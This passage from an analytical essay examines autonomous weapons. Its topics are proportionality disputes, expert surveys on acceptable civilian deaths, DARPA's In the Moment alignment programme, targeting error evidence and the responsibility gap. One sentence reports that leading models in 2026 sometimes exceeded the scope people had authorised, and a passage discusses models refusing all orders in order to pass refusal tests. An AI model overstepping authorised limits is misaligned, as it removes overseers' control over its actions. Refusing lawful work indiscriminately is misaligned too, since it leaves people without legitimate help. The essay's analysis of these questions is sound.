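In practice the builder will get Walzer's answer, because the law treats both sides alike. McMahan accepts that the law should do this, even though he thinks morality doesn't, so the disagreement matters mostly to the people who decide whether to launch. Some defend the equality of combatants by saying that soldiers act as agents of their country, or that they cannot know whether their war is just. McMahan (2007), in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*, rejects both defences and argues that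 soldiers who are unsure have reason to refuse, because they risk killing wrongly. A munition will not refuse on these grounds, so an army that replaces its soldiers with machines loses any chance that some soldiers would refuse, though Heller would expect very few to do so.

### How much risk soldiers should take

Arkin's robot can wait at a checkpoint because it has no life to lose, but waiting could endanger the soldiers it protects. How much danger should those soldiers accept to spare civilians?

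Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed a code of military ethics, which critics linked to Israel's conduct in the Gaza war of 2008–2009. *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009), a blog post about the dispute, quotes their line that "a combatant is a citizen in uniform". They argue that a state owes protection to its soldiers as it does to its other citizens, and need not endanger them to reduce harm to the other side's civilians in places it doesn't control. Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied that this puts "our" soldiers ahead of "their" civilians and erodes the distinction between fighters and everyone else.

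Margalit and Walzer imagine that Hezbollah captures Manara, an Israeli kibbutz, and that its fighters mix with the people there. In one version those people are Israelis, and in others they are not. They argue that whatever harm Israel would accept when its own citizens are at risk should be the limit in every version. Kasher and Yadlin object that a state has special duties where it has "effective control", which Israel lacked in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answer that an army would not need to attack a place it effectively controlled, and in their example Hezbollah controls the kibbutz.

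*Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) calls this the "as-if" thesis, because a commander must judge the expected harm as if the civilians were citizens of her own state. But Margalit and Walzer deny that a state must care for foreigners in every way as it does for its own citizens. They say, for instance, that the United States has no obligation to provide Afghans with health care.

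Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War’s Multiple Levels*, find that the law gives no clear answer on how far a state may protect its soldiers when doing so means more civilian deaths. Public opinion also differs between countries. In research covering the United States, Britain and Israel, Valentino and others link Israeli attitudes to stronger nationalism and to a perception that Israeli soldiers have not consented to risk their lives.

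Suppose a robot could search a house before attacking the gunman inside, but the search would take ten minutes, and he would keep firing at a platoon in the street the whole time. The robot's builder has to specify how much extra danger to the platoon is acceptable to protect anyone else who may be in the house. Walzer (2016) thinks that Kasher and Yadlin's answer amounts to zero. His own answer is more than zero, but he and Margalit don't give a figure that an engineer could use.

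### How many deaths a headquarters is worth

People who agree on every principle still have to weigh civilian lives against military gains. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether experts do this consistently. They recruited 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 other Americans. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's longer account in Hebrew, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), gives the scenarios and most of the numbers.

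Each participant read about two possible attacks by a country defending itself against an invasion. One target was the enemy's general headquarters and the other was a fairly small air base, both next to crowded neighbourhoods. To keep participants from avoiding the dilemma, the researchers told them that no less harmful method would achieve the same result. Participants who thought the target legitimate could then say that the army may attack only if no civilian would die, that it may attack almost regardless of how many civilians would die, or that it may attack only if civilian deaths would not exceed a number that the participant specified. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

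Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. So they seem to have understood the rule, but they didn't agree on the numbers. The table gives each group's median limit and the range covering the middle half of its answers.

| Group | Enemy headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
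| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Laypeople | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of these academics would allow at most 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter would allow 500 or more. Only 66 to 69 academics and 99 officers gave a number for each target, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but this much disagreement is very unlikely to be due to chance in who was sampled.

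Experts didn't agree with one another more than laypeople did. The middle half of the academics' answers about the headquarters spanned 450 deaths, compared with 90 for the laypeople. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, and combat experience made no real difference among officers. Nationality did make a difference, with American experts tending to accept more deaths and to disagree more among themselves. In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the research, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says "nobody can actually say what this number should be", referring to how many deaths a given amount of military value should permit.

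Some of this spread may come from disagreement about facts, though. The scenario said that the headquarters had considerable strategic value but that no one could predict exactly how its loss would affect the war. One academic may have imagined the invasion collapsing within a week, and another the enemy's generals moving to a spare bunker. They would give different numbers even if they valued lives identically. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar whose reply Statman and colleagues published with their report, suspects that differing estimates of military advantage explain part of the result, along with conflicting moral intuitions and the vagueness of the rule. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) explains that such estimates are difficult even with real intelligence. Experimenters also can't easily fit all the context of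 a real attack into a page of text. When critics made this complaint about another survey on civilian deaths, its author replied in Just Security that they were "of course, right" about how much context matters in real decisions.

People also disagree about which consequences of a strike should count, and someone would have to decide this even for a machine that predicted every consequence perfectly. In 1987 the Red Cross argued that only gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces count as military advantage, while the Pentagon's 2016 manual on the law of war also counts diverting the enemy's resources and attention. Some scholars would include psychological harm to civilians. Provost (2024) discusses whether the law requires attackers to give more weight to the deaths of children than to those of adults.

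Amichai Cohen, an international lawyer who also replied to the study, thinks it looks for the wrong thing. He argues that the law is deliberately vague about numbers and protects civilians mainly by making commanders take precautions and investigate afterwards. He notes that the few people international courts have convicted of disproportionate attacks had failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because too many civilians died. Machines might be good at several of these precautions. But after taking them all, a machine must still either fire or not, and if no expected civilian toll is ever high enough to stop it from firing, it isn't applying proportionality.

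Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with military lawyers, who advise commanders on these decisions. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025), which draws on military documents and conversations with current and former legal advisers, describes an effort by some American military lawyers to work out a version of the law suited to very large wars against an opponent such as China. If they succeed, the same army may read the same rule differently in its next war. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance, and turns to virtue ethics instead. Thinking about what a good commander would do may help a commander, but someone building a machine would still need to know how many deaths that commander would accept.

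### Ten strikes

In a hypothetical case, an army can carry out ten strikes of equal military value, with expected civilian deaths of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20. A flawless machine predicts these figures correctly and carries out every strike that falls within the limit people have set, so only the choice of limit affects which strikes it carries out.

| Most deaths allowed per strike | Strikes carried out | Civilian deaths in all |
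|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 9 | 46 |

The machine is the same in every row and makes no mistakes. The moral difference between one death and 46 lies entirely in the limit people chose. Raising that limit from 5 to 15 allows four more strikes and kills 36 more people, or nine for each additional strike. An officer who thinks that is too many has no grounds to blame the engineers.

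The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* points out that under the real law the limit varies with the military gain. A more realistic machine would therefore need a table of limits like the one in Arkin's governor. That wouldn't make the problem easier, because people would have several numbers to disagree about.

### What a builder can do

The builder could encode only the law. This would be useful at the extremes. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think experts can reliably recognise clearly excessive attacks, and a machine could refuse those. But most of the disagreement is about cases between the extremes, where the law requires only that the harm not be "excessive". For those cases, the builder must either leave the machine without an answer or give it her own opinion of what the law requires.

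She could let each commander set the machine according to his own values. A particular person would then have chosen the limit and could answer for it. But whether a family survives may depend on which commander is responsible for their district. That's already true of human armies, but a machine would carry out a commander's values more exactly than soldiers do, even if he cares too little about foreign civilians.

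A builder who finds this arbitrary could combine the judgments of many people, but the result would depend heavily on the method. In the experiment, the officers' median limit for the headquarters was 50 deaths, but their average was 11,448 because a few gave enormous numbers. Using the average would let those few officers decide for everyone. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it still permits strikes that nearly half of the officers reject. The result would also depend on whom the builder asks. The academics' median was 125, and the civilians near the headquarters would have no say.

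Combining opinions can even produce a decision that most of the people consulted oppose. Imagine three officers who agree that the army should strike only if the target is important enough and the intelligence is good enough. The first thinks both conditions hold. The second accepts the target's importance but doubts the intelligence, and the third trusts the intelligence but thinks the target is unimportant. Two of the three officers think each condition is met, so a machine that adopted the majority view on each would strike, although two of the three think it shouldn't.

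Finally, the machine could hold its fire whenever the judges disagree. The Andersons similarly advise keeping machines out of areas without consensus. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan take this option seriously, but they warn that sparing the enemy's civilians may expose one's own to attack or help an aggressor win. They suggest that a state might hold its fire in doubtful cases when its survival isn't at stake, and rely on its best judgment when it is. States are likely to disagree about when their survival is at stake, too.

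Someone must also decide how much disagreement should make the machine hold fire. If it needed approval from half of the officers who gave a number for the headquarters, it could accept about 50 civilian deaths. The limit would fall to 30 if it needed approval from three quarters of them, and rise to 200 if a quarter were enough. If it needed everyone's approval, a single officer who thought that no civilian may die would bring the limit down to zero. Choosing the required share therefore sets the limit on deaths, so people who disagree about the limit will probably disagree about the share too.

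The machine could instead refer doubtful cases to a person. Armies already do something similar when a strike is expected to kill many civilians. A speaker quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) described a system in which a strike expected to kill ten civilians goes to a major, a hundred to a colonel and a thousand to a general. This ensures that somebody senior takes responsibility, but it is no reason to think that a general will weigh the lives more accurately than a major. The machine also has to stop and wait for an answer.

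### Copying a chosen person

The American military's research agency has paid for a large attempt to make machines adopt the values of particular people. DARPA (2022) announced the programme, In the Moment, for decisions where people disagree about the right answer. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that AI systems are usually tested by comparing their answers with correct ones, which "implicitly requires human agreement". In the Moment instead measures how closely a system's decisions match those of a trusted human. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the resulting alignment score as a way to establish how much trust a system deserves.

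The researchers began with battlefield triage, choosing whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote scenarios that bring out attributes such as risk aversion, fairness and "moral desert", meaning how much someone thinks patients deserve help based on their behavior. Kitware, one of the contractors, describes its system in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates each option on the relevant attributes, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the chosen person's profile.

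For instance, suppose that a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 on moral desert. A thief and the man who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.1 and "treat the other man first" at 0.9. The system chooses to treat the other man first because that rating is closer to the medic's score. These numbers are invented, but *ALIGN* (2025) shows the same effect in a similar case. The unaligned model put the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set it to value moral desert highly, it put him second.

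The latest results are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides by the evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). The team measured the attributes of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and showed them decisions by AI systems that matched their values to different degrees. Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were more like their own, but the correlation was modest (about 0.22), so similarity explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a system aligned with them and an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

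That 85% is easy to overinterpret. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the programme's goal as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. But the choice that McVay and her colleagues report was between two AI systems, and someone who prefers one of them may still want a human medic.

These results don't show that the aligned decisions were right, either. People naturally trust a machine that agrees with them, even when they are wrong. One attribute in the study was how strongly a medic favours patients from his own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, so a system that faithfully copied a medic who favours his own unit could copy a breach of the law. In the Moment makes it possible to give a machine one side's answer to a disputed question, but people still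 have to decide whose answer to use.

The programme hasn't tested decisions about whom to attack. Its second phase, which began in April 2025, turned to cybersecurity and to delegating decisions with the human off the loop. The same method could presumably copy a commander's limit on civilian deaths, and the result would depend on which commander was copied.

### One answer in every machine

Critics can accept all of this and reply that automation changes the disagreement, because every machine would repeat one contested answer. They are partly right. Suppose half of an army's officers would approve a strike expected to kill fifty civilians, and the other half would refuse. If a different officer decides each of a hundred such strikes, about fifty go ahead and about 2,500 people die. If identical machines decide, either all hundred go ahead and 5,000 people die, or none goes ahead. Someone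 who has no idea which answer the army will choose should expect 2,500 deaths in both cases, but with machines the outcome of all hundred decisions depends on one answer.

It is less clear whether that is worse. When officers decide, whether people live or die depends on who is on duty, which is hard to defend. A single limit treats similar villages alike, and an army that realises the limit is wrong can correct it everywhere in an afternoon. But the army may take much longer to realise this if no officer ever refuses a strike. When officers disagree, people can see that there is something to argue about. They may miss this when every machine applies the same limit, especially if the army keeps the limit secret.

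Machines don't have to give identical answers. McVay and colleagues contrast the usual attempt to give an AI system one universal set of values with In the Moment's method, which can fit a system to each user. An army could use that method to preserve its officers' differences, but decisions would then still depend unfairly on who is on duty. Human armies can also produce identical answers by ordering every officer to observe the same limit. The danger raised in the reply is real, but it comes from imposing a disputed standard on everyone. Machines make it worse mainly because they never deviate from that standard.

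To test whether disagreement is the main difficulty, researchers could give officers and military lawyers identical forecasts of the military gain and the civilian deaths, so that they had no facts to dispute. They could also let the participants discuss the cases and compare them with earlier decisions. Kremnitzer suggests staging trials about disputed attacks to create something like precedents, which might bring opinions closer. If participants still differed widely on how many civilian deaths they would accept for a given military gain, the researchers could simulate a campaign under each limit and compare the extra deaths under looser limits with those caused by a real machine's errors.

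In the ten strikes, raising the limit from 5 to 15 added 36 deaths. If the machine with the limit of 5 had killed one unexpected civilian in each strike it carried out, it would have added only five. If real campaigns looked like that, disagreement about how to weigh civilian deaths would matter far more than the machine's accuracy. The machine's errors would be the bigger problem if the officers' limits converged once they had the same facts, or if the machine regularly mistook buses for troop carriers.

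A test like this counts only deaths, so it would miss the major at the bridge, who objects to the machine whatever the limit. To include people like her, researchers would also have to count how many participants would accept a strike by a pilot but reject the same strike by a machine.

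## How human and machine conduct compare in practice

Anyone who doesn't share the major's objection will want to know whether the pilot or the machine kills the wrong people more often. There is a fair amount of evidence about soldiers, mostly Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan. There is less evidence about machines, and much of it comes from settings very unlike war.

### What American troops said about themselves

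Arkin's low opinion of soldiers rests largely on a survey by the U.S. Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The team had reported on troops in Iraq three times before but had never asked them about battlefield ethics.

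| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |

The first row comes from the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the second from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* and the third from the Sun Journal. One in ten of the troops also reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Fewer than half said they would report a teammate for unethical behaviour.

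These numbers are bad, but they don't measure how often soldiers attack the wrong people. "Mistreatment" included hitting or kicking a civilian, and the 10% also covers needless damage to property. The figure is a share of troops rather than encounters, so a soldier who kicked one man during his whole tour counts the same as one who did it every week. Attitudes were also a poor guide to reported behaviour. More than half of the troops didn't agree with the statement about dignity and respect, yet nine in ten reported no mistreatment, though some of them probably left out things they had done.

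An autonomous weapon wouldn't kick anyone, but troops kick people during face-to-face work, such as searching a house or questioning a driver, that a loitering munition can't take over. The survey is more useful as evidence about the conditions in which soldiers serve. Long and repeated tours made troops angrier and more likely to lash out at civilians, so an army could deal with part of the problem by sending them home sooner.

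### Mistaking civilians for fighters

Honest mistakes matter more for the comparison, because better sensors might prevent them. Heller cites an estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. But McNeal's figure, in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, is a share of the occasions on which collateral damage occurred, not of deaths, and one strike can kill many more people than another. He attributes 70% of these occasions to a failure to identify the target, 22% to weapons that malfunctioned, and 8% to a deliberate decision that the military gain outweighed the harm. The American research organisation CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification.

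Both figures are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often failures happen. McNeal says that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations caused collateral damage when the military had followed its procedure for estimating it. If the 70% applies to those operations, misidentification led to such damage in fewer than seven operations in a thousand. A machine that attacked the wrong target once in a hundred missions would do worse, although someone who had seen only the 70% might think that almost any machine would be an improvement. But pre-planned operations are the careful ones, and soldiers in a firefight probably do much worse. The statistics also leave out harm that nobody noticed.

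Friendly fire is also informative, because soldiers have strong reasons not to shoot their comrades. According to CNA, it accounted for 17% of American casualties during major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. Trabucco and Heller report that in the Gulf War of 1991 it accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost (77%). These shares are high partly because the enemy did so little damage. If the Iraqi army had destroyed another hundred vehicles, friendly fire would have accounted for only 20% of the losses, even if American gunners had been no better at recognising their own vehicles.

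Experiments help explain such mistakes. In one that Heller describes, students had to say quickly whether men in pictures were holding guns. Those who held a gun themselves were more likely to see one than those who held a ball. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system gave too much weight to whichever clue about an aircraft reached them first. American cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothes more often mistook tools for guns.

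Tiredness makes soldiers' conduct worse. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. This supports Heller's doubt that soldiers often refuse unlawful orders, although cadets in a study may trust that researchers won't let them kill anyone.

Soldiers also miss targets they have correctly identified. In an Army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter hit fewer than six targets in ten in simulated combat. Machines may well aim better, but an army can get that benefit without letting the machine choose the target, as it already does with guided missiles.

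### A car in Kabul

In 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, they expected a suicide attack by Islamic State. They believed the bomb would be in a car of a particular make and model, at a particular place. They saw such a car there and attacked it with a drone. It was a civilian car, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An American nutrition charity had a presence at the location, and the drone's operators saw people moving around the compound unexpectedly. The operators disregarded both facts, which did not fit the theory that this was the bomber's car.

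An autonomous weapon would not have spared the family if its target profile had consisted of the car's make, model and location, because all three matched. Better object recognition wouldn't have helped, because people had identified the model correctly but were wrong about whose car it was. Software might have helped if its designers had made it tally the evidence against a target or estimate how many innocent cars nearby fitted the description. An officer could have asked for the same checks, but a tired officer who is sure of the answer is more likely to skip them than software built to run them every time.

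### The evidence about machines

A similar record for autonomous weapons, including their failures, would be useful. Bo points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that a great deal of secrecy surrounds military AI. Supporters therefore often rely on evidence from civilian products.

Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a security system that looks for weapons on people as they walk through a doorway or turnstile. They say it identifies the type of weapon with nearly 95% accuracy. In his own article, Heller says it recognises certain types with nearly 95% "certainty", which may not be the same thing, since software can be very certain and still be wrong. Neither figure measures how often the system mistakes a harmless object for a weapon, which is the error that would endanger a farmer carrying a tool. PatScan also scans people one at a time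 and at close range, which would not be possible with fighters on a hillside.

Some of the other examples involve perception rather than understanding. The Tomahawk cruise missile finds fixed targets by comparing the scene below with a digital map, and a flying robot developed by Raytheon and Exyn Technologies can detect dangling wires. Machines may well already outperform human eyes at such tasks, but Trabucco and Heller accept that current weapons would have trouble recognising objects in many combat situations, especially in dense cities, and that judgement is probably the hardest skill for these weapons.

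Bo adds that many states acknowledge difficulty in training systems to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting. Heller quotes the claim that existing weapons can recognise raised hands. That may be true when a man is standing in the open, but it is little evidence that they could recognise a wounded or surrendering man if his arm is broken, smoke half hides him and his rifle is still hanging from his shoulder.

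Software can also be accurate on average but work badly for one group of people. Bo cites studies in which face-recognition software was far more accurate for men than for women, and more accurate for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. A weapon with a similar fault could pass a test of overall accuracy and still be dangerous to everyone in one province.

Language models are even harder to place in this comparison. People who rate a model's moral advice highly are judging an explanation written in response to a clear description of the facts, so their ratings aren't evidence of good conduct. A weapon has to act on a blurred image before the target moves, and even a person who writes very well about proportionality may fire too soon under those conditions.

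Tests of whether a model refuses unlawful orders need similar care. A model may refuse a typed order to shoot prisoners because it recognises the words. In a war, the order might be a set of coordinates, and the model would have to work out from images that the people there had surrendered. A good test would therefore present lawful and unlawful orders in the same neutral wording and count refusals of both, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of unlawful orders. Simulated crises, in which models play the part of governments, measure escalation instead, since a model that chose every target lawfully could still turn a border incident into a war.

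In 2026 leading models sometimes exceeded the scope people had authorised, so a good score in any of these tests would not guarantee that a model would keep to its orders in the field.

### Bo's objection

Bo doubts that comparing machines with humans would mean much, even with good data about the machines. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed on how many errors are acceptable. She asks whether a weapon would be indiscriminate in itself if it was wrong half the time, or only at 70%. Studies of medical errors suggest that people tolerate fewer mistakes from AI than from other people. A weapon can also err by failing to attack an enemy, and she thinks armies must train and test for both kinds of error.

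More fundamentally, she argues that human and machine errors are often impossible to separate. Suppose an analyst labels some photographs of minibuses as troop carriers, engineers use the photographs to train a weapon, and a commander sends it to a town where everyone travels by minibus. If the weapon attacks a minibus, the analyst's mistake, the engineers' failure to notice it and the commander's carelessness all contributed, and it isn't clear whether to count the attack as a human error or a machine error.

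Heller accepts that experiments can't fully reproduce combat, because psychologists may not put their subjects' lives at risk. He thinks their studies still indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes, and he also points to statistics on how well soldiers shoot. Bo had argued that complying with the law takes more than recognising objects, and gave the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he believes it is an enemy tank. Heller doubts that telling a pickup from a tank takes uniquely human judgement. A person and a machine both have to know what the two look like, and the friendly-fire figures suggest that people aren't very good at this kind of recognition.

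Heller is right about the tank. The experiments support him less, because they show that stress, fatigue and expectations worsen soldiers' judgement but don't measure how often a particular kind of unit will attack the wrong people. This matters more on his view than on most, because he places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. A state that doesn't know how often its soldiers make mistakes can't show that its machine makes fewer. By Heller's own standard, Bo's missing statistics are therefore a reason not to use the weapon yet, unless people would obviously make mistakes at least as often as the machine.

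*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* suggests comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than comparing machines with humans directly. Its opening example is a rifle, which jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest. A trained marine who keeps the sand out may still get better results with it in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory. A weapon's reliability therefore depends on the task, the place and the user.

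The destruction of the minibus counts against the force that used the autonomous weapon, whoever made the original mistake. The same applies when a missile homes in on the strongest radio signal and hits a civilian transmitter.

### A lorry and a field of grass

Trabucco and Heller show in more detail how a comparison could work. For each rule of war, researchers would first list the mental tasks a combatant must complete to obey it. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers perform each task now, estimate how much each could improve, and identify the situations in which each is likely to do better.

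In the first scenario, an attacker sees a civilian lorry full of building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is for civilian building work. A soldier who hasn't slept, or who is listening to his commander while he looks through the sight, may get one wrong. He also expects to see the enemy, which makes an unknown vehicle look hostile.

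The second scenario is based on a real incident in Afghanistan. Women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes with no military emblem, that they are cutting grass and not digging a fighting position, and that they are holding sickles and not rifles. In the real incident, American soldiers wrongly inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks, mistook the women for men because they were carrying grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them, and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

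Trabucco and Heller expect that machines will eventually do better in both scenarios, partly because a machine won't identify somebody as armed just because it is armed itself, or a vehicle as military just because enemies are expected. That is too optimistic about software that learns from examples. If most of the people in its training pictures were fighters, it may well learn to identify people as fighters too readily. It could also have learned to classify people without headscarves as men, and made the soldiers' mistake for much the same reason.

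The list of tasks is useful partly because it shows where the difficulty lies. The first three tasks in the lorry scenario look like object recognition, but the fourth doesn't, because cement for a school looks exactly like cement for a bunker. Several fairly easy tasks can also add up to a hard one. If a machine gets each of four tasks right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Not every mistake would lead to an attack, so the rate of wrongful attacks would be lower than the remaining 19%.

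A bigger problem is that the right answer in both scenarios is not to fire, so a machine that never fired would pass. A fair test would pair each scenario with a similar one that has a different right answer, such as a similar lorry carrying ammunition or a group in the same field carrying rifles. Soldiers and machines would then have to tell the two apart, and researchers could see whether a machine spares farmers because it recognises them or because it seldom attacks anyone.

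### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

The proportion of farmers to fighters matters too. In the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the American military took an arch on the building as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, because a nearby base had one like it. Arches are common in that region, so the arch was not evidence of a Taliban base. Heller uses this case to illustrate how people ignore base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. People can easily make the same mistake when they read that a machine is 95% accurate.

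Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 people in a town are fighters. A classifier (software that sorts people into groups) labels each person as a fighter or a civilian, and is right 95% of the time about both groups. It correctly flags 190 of the 200 fighters, but it also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 civilians as fighters.

So the software flags 680 people, and 72% of them are civilians. An army that attacked everyone on the list would kill more than two civilians for every fighter, even though the software classifies 95% of the town correctly. For only one in twenty people on the list to be a civilian, the software could wrongly flag just ten of the 9,800 civilians, which means it would have to classify 99.9% of them correctly.

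If the army instead uses the original classifier along a front line where 98% of the 10,000 people are fighters, it flags 9,310 fighters and only ten civilians. The software is no better than before, but nearly everyone it scans is a fighter. An accuracy figure therefore means very little until we know where the army plans to use the weapon.

The arithmetic would be the same for a soldier who was right 95% of the time. But a soldier normally judges people who are already under suspicion, for example because of a report of gunfire from their house, rather than each of 10,000 people. Fighters are likely to be more common among those suspects. A machine could also start from such a report. The danger comes from using it to search a whole population, which is practical only because the machine is so fast.

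### Ten errors or forty

A more accurate machine can also do more harm if its speed leads an army to carry out more strikes. Suppose people carry out 100 strikes and hit the wrong target in 10% of them. A machine hits the wrong target in only 4% of its strikes, but because it is cheap and quick, the army carries out 1,000. The machine then hits the wrong target 40 times, compared with 10 times for people.

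Whether the machine has made things worse depends on how many strikes the army would have carried out without it. If the army would have carried out all 1,000 anyway, people would have made 100 errors, so the machine has prevented 60. If the army would have stopped at 100, the machine has added 30. Total errors stay below the original ten only if the army uses the machine for fewer than 250 strikes.

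The extra strikes could be worth it if they ended the war sooner. They could also be strikes on minor targets that nobody would have bothered with when each one took a crew all day. We can't tell which from the error rate. This machine would easily pass the comparison with soldiers that Heller requires. That comparison works well when a machine carries out only the strikes soldiers would have made anyway, but it leaves out the fighting that happens only because machines have made it easier. Bo has this extra fighting in mind when she warns about the speed and scale at which AI can produce targets.

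### Where machines might match soldiers

The case for parity is strongest where almost everything the weapon could attack is a lawful target. Defensive guns that fire at incoming missiles are the clearest example, and torpedoes used against submarines come close. The weapon doesn't have to be good at recognising civilians there, because there are hardly any. But people still have to check that this is true. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its captain had taken for a hostile aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had said it might be civilian. This was a human failure in the kind of setting where Heller expects machines to do better soon, and it shows that the sky over a warship isn't always free of civilians.

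Machines could plausibly match soldiers in attacks on tanks and uniformed troops in open country, though this is unproven. These targets look distinctive and people often misidentify them, but enemies can use decoys, and we can infer little from doorway scanners about how a weapon would perform. The evidence does not show that machines would match soldiers in a crowded city where fighters dress like everyone else. Soldiers do badly there too, but a machine could do worse, and even a very accurate classifier would be dangerous because so few of the people there are fighters.

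A trial could settle the question for one setting at a time. Crews with ordinary weapons and crews with the autonomous weapon would work through the same cases, which would include the twins, a realistic share of civilians and some unlawful orders. Independent examiners would know the right answers and keep the cases secret until the trial, while an opposing team tried to deceive both groups. The examiners would count the enemies each group missed and the civilians it would have killed.

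The trial would have to be large. If the true error rates were 10% and 4%, each group would need about 280 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, each group would need about 4,700 cases, or nearly 800 hours of work at ten minutes per case. Crews would also probably make fewer mistakes in a trial than in combat, because they would know that nobody was going to kill them.

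An army could get around this last problem by running the software during real missions without connecting it to the weapons. The software would only record what it would have attacked, and crews would make their decisions without seeing its output. Investigators would then visit a random sample of the places, including some where nobody fired. This would produce the statistics on human error that Bo says are missing, along with a record of the machine's errors under the same conditions. The most useful cases would be those where the software would have fired and the crew did not, because the people there might still be alive and investigators could identify them.

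## Whether anyone is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

However carefully an army tests its autonomous weapons, they will sometimes kill people they should have spared. Suppose a colonel sends an armed drone to patrol a mountain valley and attack enemy fighters. Thirty of them have laid down their rifles and are standing beside the road holding up a white sheet, and the drone bombs them. Nobody ordered it to attack men who were surrendering. It was running software that the army had tested without finding anything alarming, and investigators can't find anyone who was careless. A pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering men would face a war crimes trial, but it is much harder to say who, if anyone, should face one for what the drone did.

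### From learning machines to killer robots

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Such a machine adapts to its surroundings, so its makers and users can't fully predict what it will do. Matthias wrote that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, a claim that *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) quotes and disputes.

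Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this idea into an argument about war. He imagined a case like the one in the valley, but stipulated that the weapon knew exactly what it was doing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may not use a kind of weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the people it kills.
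2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for whom it chooses to kill.
3. The commander who sends it is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.
5. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that is and the reasons for the killing. A more practical reason is that courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically do.

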